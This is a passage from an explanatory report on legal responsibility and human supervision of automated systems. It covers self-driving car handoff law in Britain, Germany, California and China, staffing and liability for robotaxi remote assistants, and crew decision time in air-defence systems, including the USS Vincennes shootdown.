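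In two studies published in 2021, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in the same situations, regardless of which situations were harder for a machine. People's leniency towards machines seems to depend on having a human in the car to share the blame.

All these participants read short descriptions, whereas jurors hear from experts and see the company's records. The jury in *Benavides* heard such evidence and still put most of the fault on the driver, McGee, though his conduct was bad enough to explain that without any bias. Awad and colleagues worried that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers to make shared-control cars safe, and suggested that legislators may need to set the standards instead.

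## Laws that move responsibility from the driver to the company

Legislators can decide before any crash who is responsible for a car that drives itself. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from driving offences while the car drives itself, and makes a company responsible for the car's behaviour. German law lets the person in that seat look away from the road but still treats them as the driver. American states have their own rules, which leave much of the decision about responsibility to juries.

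### The company behind the car

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally under its own control, without anyone monitoring the car or the road in order to step in immediately. No Level 2 system can meet this requirement, because Level 2 systems need the driver to monitor the road.

To pass, a car must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges safety with the help of a published statement of principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

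Each authorisation specifies the roads and conditions in which the car may drive itself, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. A car that does not need one must have a licensed operator. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and its name goes on a public register.

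Under the act, if the car runs a red light, neither the driver nor the company is guilty of the traffic offence. Instead, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) add that the company may face civil penalties, and that misrepresenting or withholding safety information can be a crime. A regulator can withdraw an authorisation without proving what any manager knew, but a victim's family may not accept a withdrawal in place of a conviction.

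### The user-in-charge's immunity

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in the car and able to control it while an authorised feature does the driving. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The Department for Transport points out that many driving offences require no guilty state of mind. Without the immunity, someone reading a book could be guilty of speeding because the car had misread a sign.

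The driver's immunity can continue after the handoff, depending on whether they had time to act. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h gives back control 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, and the driver, with less than a second to react, hits it. They remain immune if the offence results from what the car did earlier and their own driving since the handoff has met the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

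The user-in-charge must still hold a licence, be fit to drive, stay awake and remain in the driver's seat. They may not use a mobile phone, so participants in the UK simulator study who played Tetris on a handheld phone would have broken the law on a real road. They are also responsible for insurance, parking, tolls and children's seat belts. Someone who moves to the back seat still counts as the driver but no longer meets the definition of a user-in-charge, so they appear to lose the immunity. They may also commit a new offence of using a car with nobody in a position to control it.

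### When the immunity ends

The immunity continues after the car issues a transition demand. The user then has a set time to respond, called the transition period, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until that period ends.

| Situation | Is the user immune from driving offences? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Yes |
| The transition period is running | Yes |
| The user has taken over | Not for their own bad driving, but still for what the car had made unavoidable |
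| The period has ended and nobody has taken over | No, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |

The act requires the transport secretary to make rules so that the period is long enough for the user "to prepare to assume, and assume, control", but it does not give a number of seconds. It also does not mention understanding the traffic, which often takes longer than reaching the wheel. Whether the law allows for that extra time will depend on how the transport secretary interprets "prepare" in the rules.

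The last row of the table has an odd result when a user sleeps through the alarms. The user can be prosecuted over what happens after the transition period ends if the car stops in the middle lane as its authorisation permits, but is immune if the car breaches its requirements and swerves into a barrier. The Department for Transport reasons that the user is responsible for ignoring a proper request but not for a malfunction. Courts also may not treat the car's behaviour as the user's own doing, so a prosecutor would have to base the case on the failure to respond. The act makes no special exception for a user who falls ill during the transition period, so that person would need an ordinary criminal defence.

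The defendant has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. A defendant who instead relies on a malfunction after the period ended need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A difference of one second could decide the case, and the best evidence is in the car's log. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* tells manufacturers to explain how to download this log and how long the car keeps it.

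### The insurer pays first

An earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. If an insured car on the government's self-driving list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anybody was careless. The legal scholar James Goudkamp considers this by far the most significant British development in civil liability for automated vehicles.

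The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. Suppose a crash costs a pedestrian £2 million. The insurer pays £2 million, or £1.5 million if the pedestrian was 25% to blame, and then has to prove a defect or negligence to recover it from the manufacturer. The injured person does not have to wait for that difficult technical argument to be settled. Dillon Angulo, by contrast, waited more than six years for a verdict against Tesla.

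The user-in-charge can also claim for their own injuries, unless the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. Responding slowly to a transition demand does not trigger this exclusion, but a court could reduce the compensation if the delay contributed to the harm. The policy may also exclude injuries to an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

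### What applies in Britain in December 2026

The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but the immunity is probably not available to anyone. In June 2026, the official text of the 2024 act still marked the whole authorisation scheme as not in force. The transport secretary cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and the government was consulting on a draft of them until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government expects to complete the scheme in late 2027.

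Some smaller parts of the act do apply. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses began in May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a car to the British public unless it is listed or authorised. Simmons & Simmons note that this applies even to advanced driver assistance, so Tesla could not sell a Level 2 system in Britain under the name Full Self-Driving.

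The official page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) listed no cars in May 2026. A Level 3 motorway system approved under UN Regulation 157 should qualify if the manufacturer designed it for use in the UK, but the Vehicle Certification Agency decides each case separately and wants evidence that the system can follow British traffic rules. Driverless taxis may be listed before any private car, because vehicles in the government's pilot scheme must be on the list, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies had tested such taxis in the capital but had not yet opened a service.

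If a Level 3 car were added to the list before the rest of the 2024 act came into force, the insurer would have to pay for a crash the car caused. The user would still have no statutory immunity from prosecution for that crash.

### Germany: allowed to look away, still the driver

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017, before any manufacturer had a Level 3 car to sell there. The current text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), treats the person who switches on the automated system as the driver even while the car is steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay receptive enough to take over when the system signals them to, or when they recognise, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

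In either situation, the driver must take over *unverzüglich*. The German government's evaluation of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), explains that this means "without culpable delay" and says that courts must judge each case on its facts. It also confirms that looking away is not in itself negligent if the driver meets the conditions, whereas looking away while using a driver-assistance system can be.

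The act requires the car to request a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve but gives no figure. Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) criticised the draft in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) for not defining a timely request. A fixed figure would have helped drivers predict their liability, but ten seconds, for example, might be generous at a motorway exit and too little for somebody asleep.

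German transport minister Alexander Dobrindt told parliament that liability in automated mode obviously lay with the producer, according to DPMA, the German patent office. But under the civil liability rules in the *Road Traffic Act*, in the English translation on Gesetze im Internet, the vehicle's holder, usually its owner, is liable for injuries regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. The driver is also liable unless the damage was not their fault. The manufacturer can be liable separately under product liability law.

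For automated driving, compensation for deaths and injuries without proof of fault is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit. This protects pedestrians well, much as in Britain, but not the person in the driver's seat, because the holder's strict liability does not cover anyone who was active in operating the car. An injured Level 3 driver would probably have to show that the manufacturer or somebody else was responsible, while a British user-in-charge could claim from the insurer.

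### What counts as obvious

Because of the word "obvious", a driver can be responsible for a failure that happened while the law allowed them to look away. Suppose a Level 3 car is approved for dry roads and light rain, and its driver is reading on the autobahn. Heavy rain begins, but the car does not detect that conditions have exceeded its limit, so it makes no takeover request. A minute later it drifts out of its lane and hits another vehicle.

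A British user-in-charge would be immune from driving offences because the car had made no transition demand. A German court would ask whether the rain had made it obvious that the system should no longer be driving. The driver could hear the rain on the roof but might not have known how much the system could handle, because that information is in the manual, which the driver may not have read.

The outcome depends largely on whose point of view the court uses to judge whether a hazard was obvious. Many hazards are obvious to somebody watching the road, so permission to look away would be worth very little under that standard. It would be fairer, and closer to the wording of the act, to ask what was obvious to a person who was reading but still receptive. Such a person would notice a burst tyre, a prolonged horn or violent braking, but might easily miss fog building up over ten minutes. Even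 under this standard, a driver who honestly failed to notice something has no defence if the court thinks any receptive driver would have noticed it.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes the requirement as a duty to monitor the vehicle, which is difficult to reconcile with the right to turn away from it. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expected the courts to settle what counts as obvious and how quickly a driver must respond. Judges will decide after a crash, when warning signs look clearer than they did beforehand. No alert marks when the duty began, so the court must choose that moment before it can say how long the driver had to respond.

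### American states and China

In California, the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever started the system. This definition works badly for traffic tickets when nobody is in the car. Since 1 July 2026, police who see a traffic violation have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer instead, as the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. The DMV then investigates, and if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

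Like a British traffic infraction, a notice puts the company's permission to operate at risk without convicting it of a driving offence, but it gives no immunity to a person in the driver's seat. The DMV describes officers dealing with a remote operator, which suggests that the agency was thinking mainly of driverless taxis. It is therefore unclear how often police would use a notice for a Level 3 car with somebody at the wheel.

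By contrast, Florida's traffic code generally treats the automated system as the operator whenever it is on, even if a person is in the car. That helps the person contest a ticket, but software cannot pay damages, so a victim would still have to sue a person or a company.

Federal law mostly leaves it to the states to license drivers and decide who pays after a crash, while NHTSA regulates how manufacturers build vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill introduced in the House in February, dealt with safety cases and limits on state regulation of automated systems. As introduced, it did not settle whether the user or the manufacturer is at fault when a handoff fails.

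China has allowed Level 3 driving through pilot schemes. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two models for designated roads, one from Changan in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Fleet companies, not private buyers, were to run them. Local rules in Shenzhen, in force since 2022, put more responsibility on the user than British law does. If an automated car with a driver is at fault, the driver compensates the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Britain also compensates the victim before any claim against the manufacturer, but the victim can collect from an insurer, whereas a Shenzhen driver is personally involved from the start.

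### Mercedes's promise and the market for Level 3

Manufacturers can also accept responsibility voluntarily. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, its Level 3 motorway system, in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. The company told American journalists that it would accept responsibility for the car's driving while Drive Pilot was on. Headlines often left out that the promise covered failures of the system in proper use and did not cover drivers who neglected their duties, for instance by ignoring a takeover request.

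The exclusion matters because disputes over handoffs are usually about whether the driver neglected a duty. Mercedes could accept liability for every defect in Drive Pilot and still argue that a particular driver had responded too slowly. The promise also could not stop a prosecutor from charging the driver or a victim from suing the owner. Still, the promise was more than most carmakers offered, and it gave Mercedes a financial reason to make takeover requests early and clear.

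Few people had a chance to rely on it. In April 2021, almost four years after Germany legalised the technology, the German government knew of no application to approve a Level 3 car in the country. Japan had by then approved one from Honda. Mercedes's Drive Pilot was limited in Germany to 60 km/h at first and 95 km/h later, and it worked only on suitable motorways in good conditions. In January 2026, Mercedes decided to leave it out of the updated S-Class for the time being because of weak demand and high costs. BMW, which had sold a Level 3 system in the 7 Series since 2024, was reported to be planning the same. Both companies turned to more capable Level 2 systems, which are cheaper to build and leave the driver responsible throughout.

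### A crash four seconds after the request

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 110 km/h while its user reads a magazine. It issues a takeover request for roadworks and gives the user ten seconds to take control. Four seconds and about 122 metres later, it hits a maintenance van, injuring a worker. The user has put the magazine down but has not touched the controls. Magazine readers in the UK simulator study took slightly longer than four seconds on average, so this user was not unusually slow.

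The entries in the table apply when the car is insured. For Britain, the car must also be listed and authorised, and the 2024 act must be fully in force.

| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the person | User-in-charge | Driver | Operator |
| Driving offences | Immune, as six seconds remain | Possible if the delay was culpable | Possible under ordinary traffic and criminal law |
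| Who compensates the worker | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The holder, without proof of fault; the driver too, unless not at fault | Whoever the worker proves liable |
| Main consequence for the company | Loss of authorisation, penalties, a claim from the insurer | Product liability | Product liability, possibly a notice of noncompliance |

In Britain, the user would need the car's log to prove that the collision happened before the ten-second transition period ended. That proof would give them a full defence to a charge of careless driving. The regulator would want to know why the car hit a van after four seconds, since it was supposed to drive safely for all ten.

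A German driver who took over four seconds after the request could argue that this was not a culpable delay, and the experiments would support that argument. But if a camera inside the car showed that the driver had glanced up three seconds before the request and seen the signs for the roadworks, a court might decide that the need to take over was already obvious then, which would make the delay seven seconds.

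A California jury would have to decide what a reasonable person would have done, with no fixed period or statutory duty to take over on request to apply. Suppose the worker has $1 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $1 million in pain and suffering, and the jury puts 20% of the fault on the user and 80% on the manufacturer. Under California law, each is liable for all of the financial loss but only its own share of the pain and suffering. The worker could therefore collect up to $1.2 million from the user or up to $1.8 million from the manufacturer, but no more than $2 million in total. If the manufacturer could not pay, a user with 20% of the fault could have to pay 60% of the damages.

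The results would be different if the user had grabbed the wheel after three seconds and swerved into the van. They would then be driving, so in Britain they would be immune only if the car's actions had led to the collision and a careful and competent driver might have steered no better in the same second. If the user had done nothing and the collision had come after 12 seconds, they would have lost their immunity unless the car had broken its own rules for handling an unresponsive user. A 12-second delay would also be much harder to defend under German or Californian law, but neither sets a strict cutoff at ten seconds.

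### Should the user keep any duty?

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Research on attention supports this position, because a vague duty to notice danger makes users the backup for failures the manufacturer did not foresee, even while they are allowed to read. Users also cannot inspect the software or judge how close it is to its limits. A company that knows it will pay for all failures before the handoff has a stronger reason to prevent them.

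The case for a residual duty is that the user sometimes knows something the car does not. They may smell smoke, hear a passenger scream, or see a police officer waving the traffic to a stop. Taking over requires little effort and could save a life. Under the British immunity, a user who sees the car heading for a person and has ample time to brake seems to commit no driving offence by doing nothing, which few people would think is right.

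A duty to act on danger the user has noticed would deal with that case without requiring the user to watch for danger. It would be narrower than the German rule, which also covers what the driver ought to have noticed, and prosecutors would often struggle to prove what the user saw. Cameras inside the car could help, but they can misjudge where a driver is looking, as one apparently did in the Philadelphia crash.

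## Remote operators and the supervision of several machines

A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat. When it cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote worker, who may be in another state or country. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that worker is a remote driver if they steer, brake or accelerate the car in real time, and a remote assistant if they only give the car information, advice or a new goal while it drives itself.

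Remote driving is a full handoff because control passes to a person. With remote assistance, the person takes over a single decision, such as whether to wait for a blocked lane to clear, while the software continues to steer and brake.

In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), answered US Senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote staff. All except Tesla said their staff only assist. Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill or near it and going no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that falls between assisting and driving. It lets a worker prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

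### Joining from a distance

Someone in the driver's seat can feel a skid, a slope or a wheel touching the kerb. A remote driver has to infer all of this from camera images, which make distances harder to judge and may not show the area the driver needs to see.

The images also arrive late, and the driver's commands take time to travel back. On Motional's network, information takes about 300 milliseconds to reach the worker and 80 to return. Motional's staff do not drive, but a remote driver with that connection would lose 0.38 seconds on top of their own reaction time. In that time, the car would travel 11.6 metres at 110 km/h but only 1.7 metres at 10 mph, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no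 equivalent figure for remote assistance.

The bigger problem for remote assistants is that they join the scene midway, so they see a stopped car and a question but not the minute of traffic that led up to it. In Lu's video experiments, people needed 7 to 12 seconds to build a fairly full picture of the traffic. Waymo says in its letter that its cars get advice "in a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the worker spends looking. That may be enough to answer a narrow question, but it leaves little time to notice anything else. Zoox gives its assistants some context by showing them what the car has detected and what it plans to do.

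Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those overseas. The extra tenth of a second matters little when the worker takes several seconds to answer, though Markey's office treats it as a risk of using overseas staff. The office's concern about driving licences is more persuasive. Waymo's workers in the Philippines need a Philippine licence but not an American one, although the company says it trains them in local road rules.

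### Crashes and a wrong answer

Remote drivers have crashed at least three Teslas, according to Electrek (2026). In July 2025, a car in Austin, Texas, would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade in Austin at 9 mph. The third crash, in Houston, scraped the car's bumper but injured nobody, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*.

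Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. These drivers also took over where the software had got stuck, which probably made the manoeuvres harder than ordinary driving. Network delay is unlikely to fully explain the crashes, since a car at 8 mph covers only about a metre in 0.3 seconds.

A remote assistant can cause a dangerous manoeuvre without touching any controls. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant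 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed it. Nobody was hurt.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when a worker suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it. But the Waymo sent a query about the bus because its software had low confidence, so the software had little basis for rejecting the answer. A safer design might have kept the car stationary until a second person agreed or the bus moved off.

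Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence had contributed to the mistake. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain it.

Remote assistance also cannot prevent a collision that develops in a second or two. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo that had been travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb after the collision.

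### How many machines one person can supervise

A remote worker who helps one car may keep another waiting. Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines one person can effectively operate the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. (Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort, because much of the work is mental and hard to time.)

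Each machine occupies the person for a fraction of every cycle, namely the interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. The fan-out is one divided by that fraction:

number of machines = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can run by itself for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, it takes up 30 seconds of an operator's time in every 330. One operator can therefore supervise 300/30 + 1 = 11 machines.

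An operator supervising 11 machines would have no free time, and the machines would have to need help one after another, never two at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Keeping the operator below that level would reduce the number of machines from 11 to seven.

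Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the formula. A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting per intervention, the example becomes 300/(30 + 20) + 1 = 7 machines.

The formula treats all waiting as time the operator has lost. This makes sense when the operator has failed to notice a problem, but less sense when machines are queued, because the operator is then working on another machine and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit on how many machines someone could handle, not a forecast.

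An operator who switches machines also needs time to regain situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell include this time in the interaction time but could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood what it was doing. Cars that request help should reduce the time lost to unnoticed problems, but the operator still has to make sense of each new scene.

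### Tests with drone operators

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Most were in the armed forces or training to be officers, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each had one of four levels of computer support. At the lowest, the computer provided a table of times and targets, and at the highest, it armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

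Waiting caused by problems the operator had not noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier session into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%. The 36% reduction was for people with the most automation, so even they lost a good deal of time to problems they missed.

More help from the computer did not always reduce the waiting. One version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but people using it became so absorbed in fixing future conflicts that they overlooked drones that needed immediate attention.

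Only three people tested each level of support. The experiment shows how people lose time, but because everyone had four drones, it does not directly test how many they could manage. Olsen and Goodrich describe a more direct method, which is to give someone more robots than they can handle and count how many are working effectively at any moment.

### Robotaxi staffing

Waymo has disclosed the most about its staffing. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though some vehicles would have been parked or charging.

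Waymo's assistants take requests from a shared queue and do not watch particular cars, but the formula still gives a rough idea of their workload. If each request took 30 seconds, 43 cars would keep one assistant fully occupied if each car asked for help once every 21.5 minutes. To keep the assistant less than 70% busy, each car could ask only about once every 31 minutes. Nobody outside the company can check whether the cars ask that rarely. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before anyone answers, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

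The companies revealed more about where their staff work and how fast their networks are:

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Usually 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
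| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines. A specialist Waymo team in the United States handles collisions and speaks to the police. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's staff get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

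Average workloads are a poor guide to what happens when many cars get stuck at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused automated vehicles to stop more than 1,500 times, and some blocked fire engines and ambulances. Emergency staff who rang the companies' hotlines waited up to 53 minutes. These figures come from a trade union, SEIU California, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

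If 1,500 cars requested help at once and each needed 30 seconds, 70 assistants would take nearly 11 minutes to help them all. The companies say that a car that gets no answer can stop safely on its own, but a car stopped in a junction can still block an ambulance.

The union sponsored a California bill, SB 1246, which in its March 2026 version required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. The workers would have to be in the United States and hold a California licence. At that ratio, they could clear the same 1,500 requests in 90 seconds. But Waymo would need about 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and on an ordinary day most would have little to do. The bill also limited response times. Such a limit addresses the danger more directly, and would let a company choose between hiring more people and building cars that need less help.

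### Who answers for a remote worker's mistake

A remote driver is still driving, so they can be liable in negligence for a crash they cause. In Britain and the United States, an employer must normally pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. Tesla's remote staff are its own employees, so someone injured in a crash like those in Austin could sue the company without proving a defect in the car.

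With remote assistance, responsibility for traffic violations falls mainly on the company. California's notices of noncompliance cover violations in autonomous mode, which the California DMV defines as when the automated system is driving. This appears to include a car that follows bad advice, but not one that a person is steering remotely. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was not the car's driver.

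If the car had hit a child, the family could have argued that the assistant was negligent, that the software was defective, or that Waymo had designed the process badly. The last argument would not depend on blaming the assistant, who had only a few seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. That argument would also help the family if the assistant worked for a contractor, as Waymo's overseas staff do, because companies are generally less likely to be liable for a contractor's negligence than for an employee's.

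In Britain, a user-in-charge must be in the car, so a remote worker does not get the immunity that comes with that role. Once the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, a car without a user-in-charge will need a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. If the operator's remote assistant gave bad advice, the regulator could act against the operator. The car would still be driving itself, so its insurer would probably have to compensate any victim first.

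Those rules do not cover a car that a person drives remotely. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that remote drivers face the same criminal liability as other drivers, but not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. It also recommended that victims receive compensation without having to prove fault. A remote driver who blamed the connection would need the company's record of the network delay at the time of the crash.

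## Supervising weapons that select or engage targets

A robotaxi that gets stuck can usually wait for its remote assistant, but the crew of an air-defence battery may have less than a minute to decide whether the object on the screen is a missile. A mistake could let a missile kill the people they protect or lead them to shoot down a passenger aircraft.

### How machine and crew divide the work

An air-defence system has to detect an object, classify it, rank it against other threats and fire. In Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, the radar and software do most of the detecting, classifying and ranking before the decision to fire. The crew adds information the radar cannot provide, such as reports from other units, known flight routes and the rules of engagement, which set out when the crew may fire.

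*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes of the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who freezes in semi-automatic mode may let a missile through, whereas one who freezes in automatic mode lets the system fire at anything it has misclassified. The operator can still abort the interceptor in flight if they notice the mistake in time.

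Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of US Army air-defence systems, thinks the main problem with Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. The crew has few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, where the software is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

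When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley says the Army came out of the Gulf War with too much confidence in automatic mode.

Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, lets the crew write some of its rules in advance. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one such rule labelled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they were flying above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). No airliner flies that high and that fast, and the crew had to identify slower and lower aircraft themselves.

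Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. The Vincennes had two, but one was broken, and the crew had set the other to automatic with a "hold fire" order in place.

### The time left for judgement

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, first appears on radar 25 kilometres away. It will arrive in 83 seconds, but the crew cannot use all of them. If the interceptor has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out, the crew must launch early enough for it to get there:

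time for judgement = (detection range − last intercept range) / missile speed − last intercept range / interceptor speed − time to classify

The missile reaches the 5-kilometre mark 67 seconds after detection. An interceptor averaging 900 metres per second needs about 6 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 61 seconds of detection. If the radar and software take 10 seconds to classify the missile, the crew has 51 seconds to decide whether to fire.

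The table shows how quickly that time disappears under the same assumptions.

| Missile | Arrives after | Last moment to launch | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 300 m/s, detected at 12 km | 40 seconds | 18 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1,500 m/s, detected at 25 km | 17 seconds | 8 seconds | None |

A missile skimming the sea may not rise above a ship's horizon until it is much closer than 25 kilometres, so the second row is realistic. In the third row, the last moment to launch comes before the software has finished classifying the missile.

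The 51-second figure allows for only one shot. To have time to check the result for 5 seconds and fire again if the first shot misses, the crew would have to launch the first missile within 47 seconds of detection, which leaves 37 seconds for judgement. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has to divide those 37 seconds among them.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. Intelligence reports had warned the ship of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

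| Time before the captain's decision to fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Radar detects the aircraft 87 km away |
| About 5 minutes | The ship begins radio warnings, which the aircraft never answers |
| About 4 minutes | Crew members report that it is an F-14 |
| About 3 minutes | The captain tells his superiors that he will fire at 37 km unless it turns away |
| About 2 minutes | It passes 37 km, climbing through 10,000 feet; the captain holds fire |
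| 20 to 30 seconds | A console operator begins reporting that it is descending |
| 0 seconds | The captain turns the firing key |
| 38 seconds after | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing everyone on board |

The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed continuously, and the operator who reported a descent had a display showing the climb. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators suggested that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They also thought he might have read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others might have mistaken it for the altitude.

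Nobody corrected him. The captain's large screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. The captain's air-defence adviser had the altitude on a smaller display in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

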